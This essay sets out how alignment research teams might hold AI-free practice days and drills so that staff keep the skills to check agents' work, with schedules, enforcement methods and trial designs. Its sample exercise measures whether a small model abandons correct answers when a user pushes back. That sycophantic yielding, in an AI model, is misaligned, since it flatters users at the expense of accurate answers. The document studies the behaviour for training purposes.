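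- Teams that reach for AI by default miss chances to write ordinary scripts, which would reduce their spending on tokens.
- Coding by hand can be more enjoyable.
- If AI makes people so productive, they can afford a day without it.

The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because the more AI speeds up work, the more output a team loses by going without it. If AI raises output by half, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves, a team that works one day a week without it loses about 7% of its weekly output. If AI triples output, the team loses about 13%.

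By the end of August 2026, the page listed one participating organisation, htmx itself. Companies get onto the list by messaging the author, so others may hold such days without appearing there. The page reports no results.

According to Лубнина's column in the Russian news outlet Kommersant, *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, partners at Boston Consulting Group advise companies to introduce days without AI, much as schools set tests without a calculator. Dropbox's managers have gone on retreats without phones or laptops, but people don't do their normal work on a retreat.

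### One engineer's Mondays

The best dated personal account is an anecdote, *No AI Mondays* (Adamakis, May 2025), in which a senior software engineer explains why he starts each week without AI. He already knew how to write unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. But when he began testing with Storybook, a tool for building and checking parts of a user interface, he couldn't work out why tests failed. The AI fixed the errors and wrote some of the tests, but he wasn't learning.

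He now uses AI for repetitive tasks he already understands and works out unfamiliar problems himself. On Mondays he doesn't use AI at all, and if he gets stuck he keeps working on the problem until he solves it. He fears his skills will fade otherwise, although the Storybook episode is about failing to learn a skill, not losing one.

Adamakis gives no before-and-after comparison, so his account shows only that one experienced engineer found the habit worth keeping. People may learn little from practice if they stay stuck and get no explanation. A colleague who is also working without AI could give them one.

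### What a team day adds to practising alone

A day without AI can show a team where it depends on AI before something goes wrong. An anonymous engineer quoted in Futurism's *Software Engineers Say They're Losing the Ability to Code* was frightened to discover that they had forgotten how to build an interface in Laravel, a common web framework. On a planned day without AI, a team can find such gaps together and see whether they affect one person or everyone. If nobody on a research team can start a training run without the agent that wrote the launch script, that is more urgent than one person forgetting some syntax.

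A manual day might also bring back the habit of asking colleagues for help, which Mali and colleagues' respondents said they did less when using AI. Arne Sjöström of Culture Amp, which sells software for employee surveys, argues in ITPro's *What is 'friction-maxxing' and should leaders embrace it?* that less convenient ways of working restore focus and personal contact. But Atlassian found that people collaborated just as much on Play Day as on Pause Day. Recruiters may need each other's help less than programmers do, or one day may be too short to change the habit. A team that wants more conversation should probably plan for it, for example by pairing people up.

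The clearest advantage is that nobody gives up AI alone. A developer who goes without AI every Friday while colleagues keep using it falls behind them by the 7% in the earlier example, and some employers would notice. Futurism reports that companies including Meta have used leaderboards to show which employees use the most AI tokens, and Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a report that other companies require a set amount of use. When the whole team stops, everyone slows down together and their manager has already agreed to it. The team can still fall behind other teams and competing laboratories, which carry on as usual.

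### Why ordinary work makes poor practice

A researcher might spend an AI-free Friday on two meetings, a grant report and comments on a colleague's draft. This work may take longer without AI and still not exercise any skill needed to run or check an experiment. Researchers can also ask an agent on Thursday to write the code they would otherwise have written themselves on Friday.

When the day does include experiment code, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a bug can go unnoticed. Whoever wrote it then gets no useful feedback, and the mistake may end up in a real result. A day of ordinary work without AI therefore fails at least one of the tests for a good practice format, and often several.

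### A manual day for a research team

General searches turned up no alignment organisation, AI laboratory or research training programme that has publicly described a team day without AI, though some may hold them without announcing it. The closest public examples are restrictions on individual learners, such as Nanda's rule that they use AI only as a tutor for ARENA's exercises. The following design for six people is therefore untested.

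The team clears its calendar and replaces its ordinary work with one shared problem. The shopping-rewards company Fetch also cleared its calendar, but to get employees to try AI. In Entrepreneur's *Here's How I Got My 900 Employees to Love Using AI* (2026), its cofounder says that staff had been too busy with their jobs, so the company cancelled nearly everything else for four days in June 2025.

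A seventh colleague, the setter, prepares the problem and runs the experiment beforehand, using AI if they like. Suppose the question is "Does a small open model give in when a user pushes back?" Each pair gets 300 multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Their program asks the model each question, replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and records whether the answer changes.

| Time | What happens |
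|---|---|
| 9:30 | The setter explains the question and the rules, and everyone spends 20 minutes writing a design alone |
| 10:00 | Each pair combines its two designs and writes down a predicted figure |
| 10:30 | Pairs write the code, swapping who types every half hour |
| 14:00 | Pairs run the experiment and look into anything surprising |
| 15:00 | Each pair searches another pair's code for mistakes |
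| 15:45 | The whole team compares figures and discusses the day for an hour |

Nobody may use agents, chat assistants or AI line completion, but documentation and ordinary web search are fine. Alignment researchers need one extra rule because the experiment runs on a language model. They may query the model as the subject of the experiment but can't ask it for code or advice.

People anonymously record any AI use on a shared tally, because a named list would encourage them to hide it. According to a summary in Atlassian's *The Teamwork Lab*, workers who disclose using AI are judged far lazier than peers doing identical work, unless their company celebrates AI use.

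Newcomers should work with experienced colleagues and type first, or the experienced person may do all the thinking.

### Comparing three answers

The setter deliberately leaves "give in" undefined. Suppose the model answers 200 of the 300 questions correctly at first, and the pairs report:

| Pair | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every changed answer | 110 of 300 (37%) |
| B | Correct answers that the model abandoned | 50 of 200 (25%) |
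| C | The same as pair B, but its program also counted 20 replies it couldn't read | 70 of 200 (35%) |

Pair B's figure is the best of the three, though a majority vote would have rejected it because pairs A and C nearly agree. Pair A included 60 wrong answers that the model changed when questioned, which is often what a user would want. Pair C has a bug that affects those 20 replies, in which the model apologised at length and then kept its answer.

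The setter then reveals a control that no pair ran, which was asking each question again without pushback. If the model still abandons 20 of its 200 correct answers, pushback explains only 15 of pair B's 25 points. The comparison gives everyone specific feedback the same day, which an ordinary manual day lacks.

The discussion uses the same questions each time, so that the team can compare one manual day with the next:

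- What did each pair count, and why do the figures differ?
- Where did you first want to ask an AI, and what did you do instead?
- What did only one person in the room know?
- Which decision in your code would be hardest to defend?
- What should the team practise by hand, and what should it give back to the agents?

The fourth question draws on comments from two people interviewed by IT Brew. Cassidy Williams of GitHub considers it a sign of fading skills when developers can't answer questions about their own code. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, recommends an "oral defense" of any AI output that a developer accepts.

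The second question helps a team decide which skills to practise and which tasks to leave to agents. Suppose every pair got stuck running questions of different lengths through the model in one batch. The shorter questions need filler tokens, which must go at the start with most language models. If they go at the end, the model continues from the filler and its answers get worse, usually without an error message. This would be worth practising in someone's next unaided coding session. If the pairs only missed help with chart labels, agents can keep doing that.

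The next morning, someone gives an agent the setter's original question. If it picks a definition of "give in" without mentioning others, the team knows what to ask for in future instructions. If it points out the ambiguity and runs the control, the team learns it can rely on the agent for more than it thought.

Atlassian suggests repeating its two days monthly or quarterly. Either interval is reasonable for finding weak spots, but quarterly is too rare to maintain a skill, judging by the three-week gap between practice sessions that suits a six-month goal. People who find a weakness still need shorter sessions of their own to work on it.

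## How could a research organisation adopt these formats?

Half a day every two weeks is enough to practise each skill about once a month. This takes four hours out of every eighty, or 5% of working time.

A team of twelve alignment researchers might have four who are new to experiment code and eight who wrote it for years before they began handing it to agents. Half a year contains 13 of these half-days, with two used for tests, one left empty and ten used for practice.

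| Format | Newcomers | Senior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided coding | 5 sessions, mostly training loops | 1 session, from an empty file |
| AI-free replication | 2 sessions on one published result | 2 sessions on an experiment of their own that an agent wrote |
| Planted-bug drills | 2 sessions | 4 sessions, one of them spent preparing a drill for others |
| Paper design and hand derivation | 1 session | 3 sessions, on experiments they are about to run |

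Newcomers do the most coding because they are learning it for the first time. They may use an AI as a tutor, except in the drills. Writing a loop every four weeks is close enough to the three-week gap that suits a six-month goal. The team also adds about 12 hours to each newcomer's first fortnight so that they can get a first loop working.

Senior staff mostly practise design and checking, because they still do that work when an agent writes the code. Anyone who does badly in the coding session, or starts using an unfamiliar library, switches to the newcomers' mix for that skill.

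An organisation could give more practice hours to newcomers or to senior staff, depending on what it wants the practice to achieve. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping a worker involved lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, the firm gains most from involving the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If they can leave, it may gain more from involving the more skilled, who place the most value on a job that builds their skills. The paper is purely theoretical, but alignment researchers do change employers, so practice time might help an organisation keep its senior staff.

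### What the hours would otherwise buy

If everyone works 46 weeks a year, the team spends about 1,100 hours a year on practice, which is 0.6 of a full-time post. At the $150 an hour that METR (2026) paid experienced open-source developers in its first productivity study, that time would cost about $166,000.

The actual loss is probably smaller, because agents can run experiments while people practise, and senior staff spend half their sessions on designs and re-implementations that the team can use. But somebody has to write the first tests and drills, so the formats take more staff time in the first half-year than later.

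A serious objection to this practice is that competing laboratories will have those 1,100 hours for other work, and if agents soon check experiments better than people do, the team will have preserved a skill that nobody needs. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a human fallback becomes less valuable as AI becomes more reliable. But the practice takes each person only a little over two working weeks a year, and nobody knows when human checking will become unnecessary. People who never learned to check can't pick it up in the week an agent's mistake turns up in a paper. In TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away*, Osmani adds that "Regardless of how much AI helped, a human has to take responsibility". That justifies keeping some people who can check, though perhaps not all twelve. It also assumes that practice preserves the skill, which no trial has shown for researchers.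 The sensible answer is to cap the hours, test whether people still catch errors that AI reviewers miss, and end the practice when they no longer do.

### Keeping AI out of the sessions

A rule against AI doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. In the first pilot of the Trio trial, which had 39 participants, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In a second pilot with 107 participants, they gave more explicit warnings, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used AI for both the coding and the quiz. They then moved to a platform with screen recording, where they ran two more pilots with 20 people each and confirmed that the no-AI group had complied. The new platform may also have had more conscientious participants, so the recording may not fully explain the improvement.

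Researchers who want to keep a skill have less reason to cheat than strangers working for a flat fee, but they may avoid the exercise instead. In its second productivity study, METR paid 57 developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. In a practice programme, researchers with the same reluctance would skip sessions and choose easy exercises. METR is considering fixed tasks and shorter, more intense experiments for its own research. Both ideas also suit practice, with a colleague choosing the task and the session ending after four hours.

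An organisation has four main ways to enforce the rule:

| Method | What it prevents | Practical cost | Cost to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour rule | Little by itself, though people have to break a promise to use AI | None | None, unless people begin to suspect each other |
| Shared room | Most casual use, because colleagues would notice | Everyone needs the same half-day free, and remote staff need a video call | Low, and people have someone to ask for help |
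| Machine without network access | All use of online assistants, except on a phone | Someone must install libraries, documentation, data and a small model beforehand | Low to moderate, since the limit applies to everybody |
| Supervised or recorded session | Nearly all use | A supervisor's time, or someone to watch the recordings | High, because a record of someone struggling could reach their manager |

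The last column is a judgement, because nobody seems to have compared these methods among staff. The table leaves out software for detecting AI-written text because *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites research showing that such detection is too unreliable and inequitable to build measurement on.

How strictly to enforce the no-AI rule depends on who is harmed when someone breaks it. In a practice session, it is mostly the person who used the AI, so an honour rule and a shared room are enough. People who slip add a mark to an anonymous tally and carry on. In a test, hidden AI use spoils the evidence for everyone, which justifies using machines without network access. Recording sessions is justified only in a trial across several organisations, and even then people should consent first, and someone from another organisation should watch the recordings and then delete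 them.

### Mandatory, voluntary or protected time

Surgical training provides some evidence on whether busy professionals practise when nobody makes them. IJgosse, van Goor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fun Factor*, followed 63 trainees at a Dutch university hospital for a year. On average, they spent 17 minutes of the year on voluntary practice with keyhole-surgery simulators and 20 minutes on a video game meant to make such practice fun. Mandatory courses took 2 hours and 44 minutes. The year before, without the game, voluntary practice had come to 33 minutes, so the game added almost nothing. (The figure for mandatory courses comes from training plans, so actual attendance may have been lower.)

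Senior trainees may be the least likely to volunteer. At the hospital described in *Integrating simulation into a surgical residency program*, 80% of first-year trainees used a voluntary simulator at least once in three months, but nobody in the two most senior years did. Trainees who didn't use it mostly cited placements elsewhere (44%) or lack of time (30%), and only 11% said they weren't interested. Encouragement doesn't seem to be enough. In *Can virtual reality be as good as operating room training?*, trainees fell short of the recommended two hours a week despite constant reminders, and the hospital later made the practice mandatory.

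IJgosse and colleagues suspect that trainees skipped the simulator because they were already operating on patients and may have counted that as practice. Researchers who delegate their coding don't practise it in their daily work, but they could easily make the mistake of counting that work as practice too.

Trainees may not resent being made to practise. In *Surgical simulation training should become a mandatory part of orthopaedic education*, 84% of 557 trainees from four European countries wanted simulation training to be compulsory.

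Making training mandatory gets people to attend, but they may not use what they learn. *The Effects of Voluntary and Mandatory Training Participation* (de Jong, Jansen in de Wal and Cornelissen, 2025) covers 264 courses for Dutch police and court staff. Six weeks after their course, 728 people rated how far they had put it into practice. People who had to attend reported more use of hard skills (specific knowledge and procedures) than volunteers did, but less use of soft skills such as communication. The ratings were self-reported, and people were not assigned to courses at random.

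Writing a training loop is clearly a hard skill, so these results slightly favour a mandate for coding. Experiment design is harder to classify. *The interplay between the level of voluntary participation and supervisor support*, a survey of 311 trainees in eight companies, treats choice as a matter of degree. It found that the more freely people had chosen courses in subjects such as leadership, the more they applied what they learned.

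A programme can combine both approaches. The organisation blocks the half-day in everyone's calendar, bans meetings during it and expects people to come, but each person chooses among the exercises for their level and can miss a session without giving a reason. The people who prepare drills and give feedback need protected time too. *Training residents in minimally invasive surgery* warns that a new curriculum will probably fail unless both trainees and their mentors have protected time.

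### Keeping scores out of performance reviews

People who fear looking incompetent may get less out of compulsory practice. Gegenfurtner, Könings and colleagues (2016), in *Voluntary or mandatory training participation as a moderator*, combined 29 studies of workplace and similar training. Trainees who wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to apply less of what they had learned. The correlation was −0.07 when people chose to attend and −0.45 when they had to, but the second figure is uncertain because it comes from only two studies. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also describe a study in which publishing each person's results alongside a competition barely increased training time. Ranking staff by their scores would therefore gain little and could put off the people who most need to practise.

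The organisation should write down a few rules before the first session:

- People keep their own practice scores, and nobody collects them.
- For the half-yearly tests, someone outside the line of management gives each person a code number. The markers see only the codes.
- Managers get averages across several teams. In a team with four newcomers, even an average would reveal a good deal about each of them.
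- Performance reviews mention neither scores nor attendance.

Managers can still discuss mistakes in real experiments. Frederici suggests in IT Brew that companies watch for rising defect rates, without punishing anyone, to see whether developers are keeping their skills. This is reasonable for a whole team, but tracking each researcher's mistakes would give people a reason to keep quiet about errors in published results, which would work against the programme's purpose.

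Sims reports in *Forced to vibe code at work, programmers say their skills are deteriorating* that programmers at various companies described explicit orders to use AI or performance reviews that consider AI use. Hours of unaided practice could therefore count against them.

Amazon's new guidelines on AI use offer a useful precedent. In October 2026, the company told its engineers that AI usage figures become "deeply flawed" when they lose their connection to results, and that if AI doesn't help with a task, that is "a finding, not a failing" (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). Amazon still expects AI to be at the centre of software engineering, and the guidelines concern ordinary work rather than practice. A team could use the same reasoning to ask that usage figures leave out practice hours and that managers judge the team by its results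 over the year.

An organisation can also present practice as a way to safely use more AI, since people who catch an agent's mistakes can hand it larger tasks. Many managers already worry about staff losing skills. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they were already seeing this happen.

### Testing whether the programme works

A programme has to measure what people can do without AI, because neither the Turkish students' impressions nor their practice scores with AI reliably showed this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. In the last stage, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so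 this difference may have arisen because weaker solvers asked more often. People's results with the AI also overstated how well they later did without it. The order of the stages is worth copying because a programme needs an unassisted test before and after.

It also needs a comparison group. The fairest way to get one is to randomise who starts first, separately among newcomers and senior staff, so that everyone eventually gets the practice.

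| Week | Early group (6 people) | Late group (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline test | Baseline test |
| 2 to 20 | Ten practice sessions | Ordinary work |
| 22 | No session | Ordinary work |
| 24 | Delayed test | Delayed test |
| 26 onwards | Practice continues | Practice starts |

The schedule leaves the slot in week 22 empty so that the delayed test comes four weeks after the last session. A test on the final day of practice would partly measure what people had just been doing. The late group spends the same hours on ordinary work with AI, which is the right comparison because the team would do that without a programme.

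Each test has two parts and uses new material every time. In the first part, people spend 90 minutes analysing a data file with a hidden flaw, without AI, much like the yearly retake. The second part measures the skill that the supervision argument depends on. People review several experiments that agents wrote, each with serious errors that the organisation has since found. They may use all their normal tools, including AI. An AI reviewer then checks the same experiments alone. The markers don't know who has practised.

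Suppose the experiments contain ten errors. The AI reviewer finds six by itself, people in the late group find seven with its help, and people in the early group find eight. The practice has helped people catch one more error. If both groups, with its help, also find only six, the people add nothing to the AI's review, however well they did in the unassisted part.

### Why one team can't settle it

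With twelve people, differences like these could easily be luck. The table uses the same approximation as for the sales-target experiment, with 5% significance and 80% power:

| True gain from practice | People needed in each group | Teams of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 standard deviations | 29 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 42 |

A single team with six people in each group could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the gap in the Trio trial. Experienced people practising twice a month probably gain less than people learning a new library, so even 0.5 standard deviations is an optimistic gain to plan for.

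A large gain isn't reliable if only one team ran the test. Shen and Tamkin suspected that the effect of 1.7 in their 20-person pilot was exaggerated, so they planned the main study around half that figure, and the effect they found was even smaller.

Several organisations would therefore have to pool their results. They would need to use the same tests and marking scheme and agree on an analysis plan beforehand. Each would randomise its own staff, so that differences between organisations wouldn't bias the comparison. They would share only participants' code numbers and scores. Adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number of people needed, from 63 per group to about 40 if baseline and final scores correlate at 0.6.

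Other problems would increase the number of people needed again. If a quarter of the early group quietly let an AI do their practice and gained nothing, a true gain of 0.5 would shrink to 0.375, and each group would need 112 people. The late group may also pick up habits from colleagues who have started, which would hide some of the benefit. The benefit also needs to be measured separately for newcomers and senior staff. Research training programmes could supply enough newcomers, but finding 126 senior alignment researchers would be much harder, and there is the least evidence about them.

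A trial like this would be useful beyond the organisations that ran it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that none of the studies it reviews on general-purpose assistants links a person's AI use to that person's later unassisted performance at a meaningful scale.

### When to stop

A team that has invested in drills will find reasons to keep them, so it should set the conditions for stopping before the first session. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these are reasonable:

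- **After six months:** The team stops or redesigns the programme if people attend fewer than half of the sessions, or if the anonymous tally shows AI use in more than a quarter of them.
- **After two half-yearly tests in a row:** The team drops the planted-bug drills if the AI reviewer alone finds as many errors as people do with its help.
- **After a pooled trial with 63 people in each group:** Everyone stops if the gain is below 0.15 standard deviations, because the 95% confidence interval then excludes a gain of 0.5. This rule would end a useless programme about 80% of the time, and one with a true gain of 0.5 only about 2.5% of the time.
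- **After two years:** The programme ends unless someone makes a case for renewing it from the results.

A single team can apply every rule except the one for the pooled trial. The rule about the AI reviewer needs care because the test contains only errors that people have already found, and an AI that catches those may still miss others. The team should add new errors every six months, especially those discovered only after publication.
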